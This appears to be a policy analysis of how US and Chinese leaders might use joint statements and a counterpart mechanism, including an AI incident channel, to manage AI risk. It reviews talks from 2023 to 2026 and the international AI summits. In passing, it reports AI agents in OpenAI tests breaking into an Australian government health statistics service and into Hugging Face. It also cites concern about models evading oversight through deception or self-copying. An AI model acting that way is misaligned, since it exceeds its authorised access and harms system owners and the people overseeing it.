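# Designing a leaders' joint statement and a standing counterpart mechanism on AI risk

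## The two instruments, and what the United States and China have agreed so far

Two instruments let national leaders act on a shared danger without negotiating a treaty. A leaders' statement is a short text that heads of state or government agree and issue in their own names. A counterpart mechanism is a pair or small group of officials whom the leaders name to deal with each other on one subject. These officials meet, correspond and build working arrangements. Diplomats have long used both instruments in arms control, cyber security, climate and trade. The United States and China began to try them on artificial intelligence (AI) in 2023, and in September 2026 they agreed to set up an AI dialogue and a line for warning each other of AI incidents.

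Neither instrument makes law. A leaders' statement contains political commitments, which are promises between states that are not legally binding, and a later government can let one lapse without formally withdrawing. This informality is useful for AI because no legislature has to ratify the text and leaders can settle it in the weeks before a summit. A treaty on a technology that changes every few months would probably be out of date before it entered into force.

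### What each instrument can do

Only a leader can settle some questions. A promise that no computer will ever decide to fire a country's nuclear weapons has some credibility when it comes from the person who holds the launch authority, but the other side would have little reason to believe it from a deputy minister. Officials who want to open talks with a rival government on a sensitive technology also need political cover at home, and a statement in their president's name is about the best they can get.

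The weakness of a joint statement is that its text stays fixed. Leaders approve a few sentences, general enough to survive translation and domestic critics, that don't help when something unforeseen happens. This is a bigger problem for AI than for most subjects, because a frontier model (one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time) tends to remain one for months rather than years.

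Counterparts can define terms, exchange telephone numbers, rehearse a warning, share information in confidence, and change the arrangement when the technology changes. How far they can go depends on their mandate, the written instruction that sets out what they may discuss, decide and deliver, and by when. Officials with a thin mandate tend to read prepared remarks to each other. Their meetings are also easy to cancel. A government that dislikes a new tariff or an arms sale to Taiwan can call off a technical session with almost no consequences. Diplomats call this linkage, making talks on one subject depend on what happens in another. A standing mechanism meets on a schedule, without a new decision by leaders each time. This gives some protection because outsiders notice a missed meeting.

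The most concrete thing counterparts can build is an incident channel, a fixed line of communication for one government to warn another of a serious AI event. To use it, they must agree on a notification threshold, the level of seriousness above which a government should send a warning. An incident channel is a confidence-building measure, a step that lowers the risk of misreading the other side without limiting its forces or technology. The classic example is advance notice of a missile test.

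How far an agreement can be relied on depends a good deal on who wrote it down. Both governments endorse every word of a joint statement. With parallel texts, each government publishes the same understanding in its own words, and a careful reader can tell from the differences where the understanding ends. A readout is weaker because it is one government's account of a meeting, and the other has not agreed to it. An official's remark in a television interview is weaker still. The US-China record on AI so far consists of parallel texts, readouts and remarks, with no bilateral joint statement.

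### Why some AI risks need a line between governments

A country's courts, regulators and companies can deal with most of the harm that AI does inside its borders. They are less useful when an AI agent, a system that uses tools to carry out a series of actions with little or no human direction between steps, reaches computers abroad. This happened several times in 2026. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) describes one case, in which a model that the American company OpenAI was training and evaluating in June entered non-public parts of an Australian government health statistics service. OpenAI reported no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records.

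Australia is an American ally. If the same traffic had reached a ministry in Beijing, the defenders there would have seen an intrusion from the United States and had no quick way to tell whether it was a runaway test or an intelligence operation. The company could explain what happened, but a foreign security service has little reason to believe it, and only the US government can speak for what American agencies were doing at the time. According to EconoTimes's summary of his article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, Christopher LaRoche warns that one country could misread a technical event as an attack because the two have no shared criteria for when an incident warrants notice and no common idea of how to respond.

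Misuse by non-state groups raises a different problem because the people who can detect it and the people it threatens are often in different countries. A developer in one country may hold the only logs that show a criminal gang or terrorist cell using its model, while the targets live in the other. Companies can publish general warnings, but a warning specific enough to act on may expose an intelligence source or a weakness in the model. It takes a government to decide that this risk is worth taking and to make arrests.

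Only a government can make promises about how its armed forces will use AI. In VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, says China's military has sought to use AI to make decisions faster and so act before its adversaries. Liao warns that unless someone defines which decisions must stay with people, commanders in wartime could come to rely on whatever the machine recommends. Each side has a reason to go faster if it believes the other will. Liao also admits that there is still a shortage of concrete scenarios in which an AI error starts or escalates a war. Developing those scenarios is work better suited to counterparts than to presidents.

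Human control is the principle that people keep the power to direct, stop or overrule an AI system. A "human in the loop" is a narrower rule that a person must take part in a given decision. An officer who approves a machine's list of targets every few seconds is in the loop but arguably has little control.

### Woodside, Geneva and Lima, 2023–2024

Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping discussed AI when they met at Woodside, California, in November 2023. According to the White House, they affirmed the need to address the risks of advanced AI systems and improve AI safety through talks between the two governments. The White House's sentence about the talks did not specify a date, subjects or participants.

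The talks took place six months later, in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Officials from the National Security Council and the State Department led the American delegation, and a director-general from the foreign ministry led the Chinese one. The Americans wanted to discuss the risks of advanced systems and complained about China's misuse of AI. The Chinese objected to American restrictions on their AI industry, which in practice meant mainly the controls on advanced chips. Neither government announced a next meeting, and there was no second round before Biden left office in January 2025.

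At their last meeting as presidents, in Lima in November 2024, Biden and Xi affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The American and Chinese summaries of the meeting both include this point, so it has the standing of parallel texts. It is still the most specific thing the two governments have agreed about AI, but it covers only that decision, and not the AI that might warn a president of an attack or list his options. The commitment was easy to make, since neither government had announced any wish to hand the decision to a machine.

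Under Biden, the two countries therefore tried each instrument separately. Counterparts met in Geneva for one day, with no schedule and no agreed purpose. The leaders' meeting in Lima produced a clear sentence, but no officials were responsible for working out its implications.

### Beijing and New York, May to September 2026

Donald Trump went to Beijing in May 2026, the first visit by an American president since 2017. The visit provided a setting and a schedule for the later AI talks. *Unpacking President Trump's Visit to China* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, described it as probably the first of four meetings between the presidents that year and reported that Trump had invited Xi to the White House for 24 September. CSIS thought that Beijing wanted to prolong the trade-war truce and prevent new tariffs and export controls. The leaders also chartered a Board of Trade to manage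 tariffs and other trade business between the governments.

The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) of 17 May first lists the presidents' agreement to build "a constructive relationship of strategic stability on the basis of fairness and reciprocity". The Congressional Research Service (2026), the research arm of the US Congress, pointed out that the Chinese readouts included "strategic stability" but not "fairness and reciprocity", which the Americans had added. Six months later, Xi himself spoke of respect, fairness and reciprocity. The wording of parallel texts can therefore move closer over a series of meetings, which is relevant when the two governments cannot agree on what to call AI.

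The first sign of a separate AI conversation came on 7 September, when the state-run site China.com.cn carried a reply to a question about a coming AI dialogue, under the headline *中美将举行人工智能对话？* (2026). The reply said that the two sides were in contact on AI issues. On 20 September, Vice-Premier He Lifeng met US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer in New York for economic and trade consultations. The official Chinese report, published in China Daily as *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), mentions the AI talks only in its headline and last sentence: "They also held dialogues on AI-related issues." Bessent called the meeting "very successful", according to CNA's *US Treasury chief says meeting with China on trade, AI 'very successful'* (2026).

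A later report from Taiwan, UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, describes that Sunday's meeting as the first round of the AI dialogue, chaired by He and Bessent. It says the teams discussed AI's potential risks and public benefits and agreed there to create a dedicated line for major AI emergencies. Unlike in Geneva, the officials at the table in New York came from trade and finance, and they were much more senior. Whether AI specialists accompanied them is not public. The advantage of this arrangement is that the two governments already do business through this channel. It also puts AI in the same talks as tariffs, where concessions on one can most easily be tied to the other.

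### The Washington texts of September 2026

Xi's state visit ran from Wednesday 23 to Friday 25 September. The White House published a fact sheet on the results late on Friday night, and China issued its own account on Saturday. The American wording below comes from The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). The Chinese wording comes from *Urgent* (2026), a bulletin from the state news agency Xinhua, except for the Chinese name of the forum, which EconoTimes takes from China's foreign ministry.

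| | White House, 25 September | China, 26 September |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the forum | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Purpose | "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to SI" | "to exchange views on AI-related risks and benefits" |
| Next meeting | "by November 2026" | "in November" |
| Warning line | "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" | "a communication channel for AI-related incidents" |
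| Who staffs the line, what triggers it, what a warning contains | Nothing | Nothing |

The two versions are nearly identical apart from the name. The officials had probably agreed on a common draft and left each capital to choose the name. Both versions also refer to the "next" meeting, which retroactively makes the Sunday conversation in New York the first round.

The label "super intelligence", or SI, came from Trump, who had been pressing for it because he thinks "artificial" makes intelligence sound "fake". Four days after the summit he signed an executive order replacing "artificial intelligence" with the new term. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) of 29 September announces the order. According to the American fact sheet on the summit, the two leaders agreed to use the new term, but Xinhua's bulletin kept "artificial intelligence" and so does not support that account.

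If "SI" is simply the American word for AI, as the executive order suggests, the two texts cover the same ground. But researchers have long used "superintelligence" to mean a system far more capable than people at nearly everything, which does not yet exist. Under that definition, an "SI incident" would be rare and extreme, while an "AI-related incident" could be a fraud run with a small, old model. A government that wanted to keep quiet about an embarrassing event could use the difference as an excuse.

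The larger gap is in the last row of the table. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported on the morning after that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the line, or what kind of notice each side would give. Seven weeks later, EconoTimes found that public statements still did not explain who would staff it, which incidents count or what a government should do after receiving a warning. By then Bessent had described the channel as a way for either government to notify the other swiftly of a serious incident involving its own models. That helps a little, because it puts the duty to warn on the country the model comes from rather than the one it has harmed. But it does not settle whose model it is when a gang in a third country is running one that a Chinese company has published for anyone to download.

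The governments kept military matters separate. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported that they had also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications. If an AI system on a warship or in a command centre caused a scare, it is not obvious which of the two channels an officer should use.

The leaders' public statements that week explain why the texts provide for talks and warnings but set no limits. Before the summit, Trump wrote on social media that SI would be a big topic but that "I want to leave it exactly where it is", and added that this was China's position too. At the White House that Thursday, Xi said both countries had the ability and the responsibility to "ensure that the development of AI is always under human control". Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026) reports both remarks. A warning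 line fits both positions because it doesn't require any company in either country to build or release anything differently. Analysts cited by CBS News saw no major breakthrough in the summit but gave some credit to the working groups, which might stop a dispute from escalating.

### Shenzhen and the claim about military decisions

The presidents met again on 19 November in Shenzhen, where China was hosting the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) leaders' meeting. The Chinese readout, in Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), has one sentence on AI, in which Xi calls on the two countries to strengthen communication and coordination, guard against AI safety risks and "ensure that AI always remains under human control". The sentence comes after a passage on narcotics, illegal migrants and online fraud and before one on Taiwan. The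 remarks the readout attributes to Trump do not mention AI.

According to VOA, Trump also spoke about AI at the APEC meeting that week: "We have to be careful. We have to cherish it." He called it almost completely good, with some bad elements. He has also said that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" it. These statements don't rule out an incident channel, but they would make an American negotiator cautious about any text that looked like a rule for American laboratories.

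On 20 November, back in Washington, Bessent told CNBC that the presidents had also agreed at the meeting "that humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. He counted this among the main achievements of Trump's trip.

No known Chinese text confirms the supposed military understanding. In the readout, Xi speaks of AI in general and does not mention armed forces, weapons or operations. The readout also separates what the two sides agreed, such as drawing up an action plan for the relationship, from what Xi said, and it places human control of AI among Xi's remarks. He had used almost the same words at the White House in September, two months before the supposed understanding, so his use of them in Shenzhen is not evidence for it.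 A Czech report, Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, also found no specific limits on military systems in the foreign ministry's account. VOA adds that no written statement released after the talks contained the agreement. The declaration that China, Russia and the United States made the same month is a separate text.

Bessent may well be describing a real conversation. He had just come back from the meeting, and the idea extends what Biden and Xi had accepted in Lima and fits Xi's general position. But he was also presenting the trip's results to an American audience, and his account changed within one interview. He said first that people must take part in "any" military decision that AI makes, then that AI must not be autonomous "for major military actions", and then that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". The last rule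 would allow a general to launch a swarm of drones and let it choose its own targets for six hours, which the first would forbid. Centrum.cz asks whether approval of a whole operation would be enough, or whether a commander would have to confirm each strike. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how the understanding would operate or how anyone would monitor compliance.

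The Shenzhen understanding is much broader than the Lima promise, but much weaker. It might cover most of modern warfare, while the Lima promise covers one decision. But both governments published the Lima promise, and the Shenzhen understanding rests on a single official's description of what two other people said. An American diplomat who tried to hold Beijing to it would therefore have no agreed text to cite.

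Shenzhen was also encouraging because both governments seem willing, for now, to discuss the dangers of AI while competing over the technology. On 16 November, three days before the presidents met, the US Commerce Department tightened its limits on China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips in overseas data centres where Chinese firms can rent computing power. Such controls had been China's main complaint in Geneva, but this time the meeting went ahead and Xi still called for more coordination on AI risks. Bessent said that American laboratories had to keep their lead as a defence against "dangerous" Chinese models being used for cyberattacks, and in the same interview insisted that the military understanding had nothing to do with competition.

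### The round due in November

Bessent had laid out what Washington wanted from the dialogue in a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York on 10 November. *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times, gives the aim as guarding against shared risks and preventing "a misunderstanding between our two systems". He expected the two sides to compare how they test advanced models before release and how they keep people in charge of the technology. He also warned against illusions, since American and Chinese interests would not always coincide. The agenda is so far an American one, as EconoTimes observes that China's public summary did not list these areas of work.

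People outside the two governments disagree on how much to attempt first. In the same article, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, another Washington think tank, described a modest start with limited exchanges of non-sensitive technical information, and named distrust as the main obstacle. Gilad Abiri wants to go further. In Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), he argues that an incident channel is used only after something has gone wrong, so the natural next subject is what developers must do before they release a powerful system. He adds that an idea that has become US policy stands in the way. Bessent's exchange of testing practices comes close to Abiri's subject but doesn't impose requirements on developers. Given what Trump has said about regulation, this administration probably won't go further.

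On 17 November, the eve of the APEC meeting, the governments had still not announced a date for the round. A week later, Abiri's article said only that the dialogue was due in November. Only UDN gave a day, 27 November, and it reported that both sides had formally confirmed it. UDN also reported that teams from the two countries were settling the agenda, topics and list of participants, partly online, within the framework of the trade consultations. Searches of the English-language and Chinese-language press found no report that the round took place, or of who led it or what it produced. It may have taken place without publicity or been postponed. The deadline was the only part of the September agreement that outsiders could have checked, but they cannot tell whether it was met because neither government has said whether the round took place.

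Reuters expected Trump and Xi to meet for a fourth time at the G20 summit in Miami in December. If the November round were postponed, the summit would be the two presidents' first chance to set a new date for it themselves.

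## Choosing the parties and the form of the text

The Washington texts of September 2026 had two parties, and each published its own version. Leaders who want a statement on AI risk could instead include more governments and agree on a single text. They should choose the parties before the form, because a form that suits two presidents may not work for ninety governments.

### Two leaders, three, a few or many

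Two leaders can settle a text in weeks because only their two governments can block it. Their officials can also discuss matters that neither would raise in a large meeting, such as how fast a warning about a runaway AI agent would reach the president. But the arrangement depends on one relationship. If the two governments quarrel over Taiwan, no other party is there to keep the meetings going.

Adding a third leader is worth the extra veto if that leader controls something the promise covers. Russia has one of the two largest nuclear arsenals but no frontier AI developer, so it would strengthen a promise about nuclear weapons but add little to a conversation about testing models. A three-way summit is at least conceivable. According to a headline published alongside Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), China's foreign ministry was in contact with Moscow and Washington about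 the possibility of one.

A small group of states with frontier developers would have most of the relevant technical knowledge. Such a group can make some commitments that change what governments or companies would otherwise do, but its members first have to agree on who belongs. If membership requires having a company at the very front of AI development, the group may include only the United States and China. A looser test would admit France, Britain and several others, each with an industry to protect.

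Only a large summit gives a say to governments that will never train a frontier model but whose hospitals and banks one could damage. Large summits are slow to prepare, and the text tends to be limited to what the least willing participant will accept. In practice few participants have a real veto, because the host can publish the text without the signature of a government that dislikes it. The host loses little if a small country declines to sign, but if the United States declines, the text no longer covers the country where most of the leading companies are.

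### What the four AI summits produced

The series began at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union endorsed *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), which the UK government published. They agreed that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", and named cyber security and biotechnology as areas of special concern. They resolved to identify shared risks, support a network of scientific research, develop their own policies and meet again in 2024. An outsider could check only whether they met again. The summit also led to an international scientific report on the safety of advanced AI, and an interim edition was ready in May 2024.

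A smaller group, which did not include China, met at Bletchley on the second day. According to the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), it consisted of the leaders of ten countries and the EU, and the heads of companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The same ten countries and the EU issued the leaders' text at the next summit, in Seoul on 21 May 2024. That text, the *Seoul Declaration for safe, innovative and inclusive AI* (UK government, 2024), backed creating AI safety institutes, which are government bodies that test advanced models, and networks between them.

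This promise led to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024), which began work in San Francisco that November with members from nine countries and the European Commission. Kenya had joined, but Germany and Italy had no seats of their own. In December 2025 the members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science and made Britain its coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. The AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* reports that the members have since met again in Seoul and published a document on best practice. The network has continued despite a change of American president and the removal of "safety" from its name, but China is still not a member.

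On the second day of the AI Seoul Summit, ministers from 27 countries and the EU went further than their leaders had. The *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024) describes two kinds of severe risk. A model might give meaningful help to non-state groups seeking chemical or biological weapons, or it might evade human oversight, for instance by deceiving people or copying itself without permission. The ministers planned to work out thresholds for such risks and hoped to have proposals before the next summit, in Paris. MLex (2024) reported that China attended the ministers' session but took no part in the agreements. However, sixteen companies also promised to set their own thresholds, and according to the UK government they included a Chinese developer.

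The Paris statement of February 2025 contained no such thresholds. It dealt with inclusive and sustainable AI, and 61 countries and regional blocs signed it, according to CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit*. China signed, but the United States and Britain did not. CSIS relayed reports that the Americans disliked the emphasis on multilateralism, inclusivity and diversity. Britain, by contrast, found the text too thin. A minister, Twycross (2025), later wrote to a member of the House of Lords that it lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and did not deal sufficiently with national security. But Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, said in the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration* that it was hard to pinpoint what in the text the government disagreed with.

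Even a non-binding text can require a lot of paperwork when one party is a group. The EU's member states had to approve the Paris statement before the Union could endorse it. Officials proposed a vote by written procedure in a note on the *Endorsement of the Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial intelligence* (Council of the European Union, 2025). The Council opened the vote on 5 February, extended it and closed it on the evening of the 6th, with every delegation in favour (Council of the European Union, *End of Written Procedure*, 2025). The summit opened four days later, which left almost no time to change the wording if a member state had objected.

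The United States and China again signed the same text at the New Delhi summit in February 2026. Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges 'secure, trustworthy' AI but offers no binding steps* (2026) reported 86 countries and two international organisations as signatories and found no concrete commitments. Vikaspedia's *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026) later put the total at 91. The signatories arranged their priorities under seven headings, which CADE's *AI Impact Summit in New Delhi adopts declaration* (2026) lists as "Chakras". In the copy published by the Embassy of India, Belgrade, they "take note" of two voluntary initiatives, a charter on access to AI resources and a platform for copying successful uses from one region to another. Taking note of these initiatives doesn't commit a government to carrying them out. The closing passage, as published by India's Ministry of External Affairs,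 again refers to "voluntary and non-binding guidelines and principles". The summit created no new intergovernmental safety body.

The number of signatories roughly tripled between Bletchley and New Delhi while the language on danger became vaguer, but the size of the group explains only part of this change. At Seoul, 27 countries accepted more specific wording than 28 had accepted at Bletchley six months earlier. The hosts also shifted the focus from safety to investment and access, and the United States had a new administration by the Paris summit. A stronger lesson is that about ten governments that already had technical offices, or were building them, produced the only standing network to come out of these declarations.

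### The states left outside

A deal between Washington and Beijing excludes most of the people an AI accident could hurt. When OpenAI's model entered the Australian health statistics service in June 2026, a US-China channel would have given Australia no right to a warning. The two governments also host most of the leading developers, and they could define a serious incident in a way that spares their own companies. Fortune (2026) reported that many participants at New Delhi hoped for a way to let middle powers shape AI, so that its benefits would not go mainly to a handful of American and Chinese companies.

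In September 2026, 22 countries adopted a declaration that AI "must remain under human direction, insight and control" and pointed to the need for an independent supervisory body. The president of Finland and the prime minister of Norway led the effort, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Panel Calls For Stronger Safeguards As AI Agents Advance*. A group of this size can move quickly and use strong language, but it can't make commitments on behalf of laboratories in California or Hangzhou.

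Defenders of a two-power deal reply that others can join later. New Zealand joined the Bletchley Declaration in October 2024, almost a year after the summit, apparently without anyone reopening the text. The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 is a weightier precedent. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union negotiated it among themselves and then opened it to other countries. Most states signed, but France and China, which were building their own nuclear weapons, refused to accept limits that others had written.

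The reply works best for an incident channel, because a country that joins late gains warnings and gives up little. It is weaker for rules on what developers may do, because latecomers would have to accept definitions that suit the founders. Washington and Beijing could answer part of the objection at the start by including a sentence on how other countries may join and agreeing to pass on warnings that concern a third country.

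### The United Nations bodies in 2026

The United Nations offers the widest membership. In the Global Digital Compact of 2024, its members proposed a scientific panel on AI and a yearly meeting of governments, and the General Assembly set up both in August 2025, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Pushing For Global Consensus On Setting The Rules For AI* (2026). The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI first met in March 2026 and released its preliminary report on 1 July, days before the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance was scheduled to begin in Geneva. By November new co-chairs were planning the second Dialogue, and the Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026) urged them to use the panel's findings to organise it.

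The panel's job is to establish what is known. In a press release quoted in Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026), its members described the difficulty of providing policymakers with the evidence they need when it may be too late to act by the time that evidence is clear. The panel showed that it can respond to events in September, when it published its first thematic brief. The brief covered an incident that summer in which AI agents in an OpenAI test broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. The brief warned that the usual way of building safeguards was "unravelling", but it came about two months after the break-in, which is fast for a scientific body but far too slow for a warning.

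Tony Oweke, who negotiated on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries, also warns in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* (2026) that such a panel needs both political legitimacy and freedom from political influence, and that institutions that lose this balance wither. Leaders drafting a statement can best use the panel as a source of facts that neither rival has supplied. It can't give orders to a laboratory, and Trump's opposition to "globalist regulation" makes it unlikely that Washington will soon let any UN body do so.

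### Six forms and who must approve them

Once the parties are known, the form determines who else has a say in the text. Treaties and executive agreements (binding agreements that an American president concludes without the Senate's treaty vote) create obligations in international law, but the other forms normally do not.

| Form | Binding? | Approval in the United States | Approval in China |
|---|---|---|---|
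| Treaty | Yes | Two-thirds of the senators present, then the president | The Standing Committee of the National People's Congress decides on ratification |
| Executive agreement | Yes | The president alone, or a majority in both houses of Congress, depending on the subject | The State Council (the cabinet), or the Standing Committee if the agreement is important |
| Signed political commitment | No | The president or an official he authorises | The political leadership |
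| Joint statement | No | The White House, which must also accept China's wording | The political leadership, which must also accept America's wording |
| Parallel texts | No | The White House, for the American text only | The political leadership, for the Chinese text only |
| Oral understanding | Normally no | The president | The president |

China's rules on binding agreements come from its constitution and a 1990 law on concluding treaties. That law does not cover political statements, but the Communist Party's leadership almost certainly clears anything issued in Xi's name. Approval is therefore quick once he wants a text, but a Chinese negotiator may have no authority to change a word during a meeting.

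American presidents have more freedom with non-binding texts, but Congress has begun to monitor them. The Case-Zablocki Act of 1972 required the executive branch to send Congress the binding agreements it concluded outside the treaty process. Congress widened the Act in a defence law of December 2022. Since September 2023, the State Department has also had to report each month on "qualifying non-binding instruments", meaning those likely to have a significant impact on American foreign policy. It must also report any other non-binding text that the chair or senior opposition member of either house's foreign affairs committee requests in writing. Congress doesn't get a vote on these texts, and they remain in place if it takes no action.

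The Act has a gap that matters for AI, because it exempts non-binding instruments made under the authority of the Defense Department, the armed forces or the intelligence agencies. The Act would probably cover a significant arrangement for AI warnings run by the Treasury, but it might not cover a similar one between the two militaries. It probably would not cover a remark between presidents either, because there is no text to send.

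With parallel texts, the two sides don't have to negotiate a common wording, but they also have no agreed translation. For example, English versions of the Chinese account of the Washington summit differ. Xinhua's bulletin has "AI-related incidents", while the State Council's version, as quoted in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), has the arguably narrower "AI incidents".

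Oral understandings are even looser, and later accounts tend to overstate them. Bessent's account of the Shenzhen meeting shifted, but Rediff's headline, *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), turned it into a single firm promise by Trump and Xi.

### Why governments choose informal texts

Charles Lipson, a political scientist, gave the standard explanation in *Why Are Some International Agreements Informal?* (1991). Governments choose informal agreements to avoid a formal and visible pledge, to escape ratification, to be able to change the arrangement later, or to reach agreement fast. All four reasons apply to AI, and ratification would be especially hard because a treaty would need Democratic votes in the Senate.

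Lipson thought informal bargains give up some of the protection a treaty offers against a breach. A government that signs a treaty stakes its reputation in public, which makes breaking it more politically damaging. One of his cases is the settlement of the Cuban missile crisis in 1962. President Kennedy's brother privately assured the Soviet ambassador that American missiles would leave Turkey, but the Americans refused to put this in writing. They removed the missiles within six months. The bargain held even though it was secret and oral, but Moscow could easily check whether the missiles had gone. It is much harder for a government to check whether its rival has told it about every serious AI failure.

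In *Form and Substance in International Agreements* (2005), the legal scholar Kal Raustiala distinguishes three features of an agreement. Legality is whether it is a binding "contract" or a non-binding "pledge", substance is how far it departs from what states would have done anyway, and structure is its arrangements for monitoring and dealing with breaches. He argues that governments trade these off against each other. When they insist on a binding contract, they often protect themselves by promising less or weakening the monitoring. A pledge can therefore commit states to more change than a treaty on the same subject.

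Washington and Beijing chose an informal pledge, which by Raustiala's argument should have made it easier to agree on ambitious content or on checking compliance. The Washington texts contain little of either, so the two governments have accepted the weakness of an informal text without yet using its flexibility.

### Whether a non-binding text can change conduct

No court will enforce a joint statement, so any effect has to come from politics. The best-known mechanism is audience costs, which James Fearon set out for military threats in *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes* (1994). A leader who makes a public threat and then backs down loses standing at home. Leaders who expect this hesitate to bluff, and rivals who know this take their threats more seriously. The same reasoning extends to promises. In *Domestic Audience Costs in International Relations*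 (2007), Michael Tomz used survey experiments to test whether leaders lose standing when they back down. Americans disapproved more of a president who threatened to intervene in a foreign war and then stayed out than of one who had stayed out from the start.

In *The Cost of Empty Threats* (2011), Jack Snyder and Erica Borghard objected that this mechanism is rare in real crises. Leaders usually keep their words vague enough to leave a way out, and voters care more about whether a policy turned out well than whether it matched an earlier speech. Both points apply strongly to AI, because statements about "human control" are vague and few voters would notice that a government had failed to send a warning.

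China raises a separate difficulty, because its leader does not face competitive elections. Jessica Weeks argued in *Autocratic Audience Costs* (2008) that many authoritarian leaders still answer to colleagues who can remove them, but that this restraint is weak where one man controls the elite. Xi seems closer to the second case, so Washington would be unwise to count on embarrassment at home to hold him to a joint statement.

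A public text can also help officials overcome resistance within their own government. An official who wants a duty desk staffed at night or a budget for joint tests can cite the president's words to a ministry that objects. The other government can cite them too, and can threaten to stop sending warnings if it receives none. Neither form of pressure depends on voters, and for a technical subject both probably matter more than audience costs.

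George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom pointed out in *Is the Good News About Compliance Good News About Cooperation?* (1996) that states keep most of their agreements partly because they mostly agree to things they already meant to do. A high compliance rate may therefore show only that the promises were shallow. Leaders should therefore include at least one item that neither government is already doing and that the other can see, such as a test of the warning line by a fixed date.

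### How the Shanghai Communiqué recorded disagreement

Governments often drop a joint statement because they disagree too much. The United States and China issued one in February 1972, during President Richard Nixon's visit to China, even though they had no diplomatic relations and were backing opposite sides in Vietnam. Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, had brought a conventional draft of agreeable generalities to Beijing the previous October. He recalled in his memoirs that Premier Zhou Enlai rejected it and proposed that each side state its own position plainly.

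The Shanghai Communiqué therefore has separate American and Chinese passages inside one agreed text. The Chinese declared that "countries want independence, nations want liberation and the people want revolution". The Americans reaffirmed their ties with South Korea and Japan. China repeated its claim to Taiwan. The United States acknowledged that Chinese on both sides of the Taiwan Strait held that there was one China and that Taiwan was part of it, and said that it did not challenge that position, but did not adopt it as its own.

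Both governments nevertheless made commitments. They jointly stated that neither should seek hegemony in the Asia-Pacific region and agreed to stay in contact, including through visits to Beijing by a senior American representative. The United States, in its own passage, called the withdrawal of its forces from Taiwan its "ultimate objective" and promised to reduce them as tension in the area diminished. Using separate passages allowed the text to include this commitment without China endorsing the condition or the United States endorsing China's claim to Taiwan.

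An AI text could borrow this design. In its own passage, the United States could reject global regulation and use the term "super intelligence", while China could object to chip controls in another. A short common passage could commit both to warn each other and to meet on fixed dates. Because the text would state the disagreements over terminology and chips openly, they need not delay agreement on the rest. Unlike with parallel texts, both governments would have approved every line, including the descriptions of where they differ.

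The comparison is limited because Nixon and Mao shared an adversary in the Soviet Union, while no common enemy pushes Washington and Beijing together over AI. Careful ambiguity also postpones disputes without settling them, and the two governments still argue over what the United States accepted about Taiwan. Such ambiguity is tolerable in a statement of principle, but it would be dangerous in the common passage on an incident channel, because an official reading that passage during an incident has to know whether to call.

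### Matching purpose, parties and form

The combinations below are starting points based on the strengths and weaknesses of each choice. A government may have to accept a weaker form of text to get the right parties.

| Purpose | Parties | Form | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warn of serious AI incidents | The United States and China, with a clause for others to join | Joint statement, with detailed working arrangements between officials | Third countries depend on the two powers at first |
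| Keep nuclear launch decisions with people | The United States and China, then Russia and other nuclear states | Joint statement in identical words | Outsiders cannot verify it |
| Keep people in charge of other military decisions | The United States and China | Signed political commitment with agreed definitions | Slow, because the armed forces must agree on the terms |
| Open talks despite deep disagreement | Two leaders | Communiqué with separate and common passages | The disputes remain |
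| Compare methods for testing models | States with frontier developers or capable testing institutes | Signed non-binding arrangement between institutes | Security agencies may limit what experts share |
| Build a shared view of the evidence | All UN members | Reports from the scientific panel, followed by a non-binding declaration | Slow, with no power over developers |
| Limit what developers may build, with inspections | At least the United States and China, then other states with frontier developers | Treaty, or executive agreement approved by Congress | Years of negotiation, and opposition from the current US administration |

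## What earlier short statements by leaders achieved

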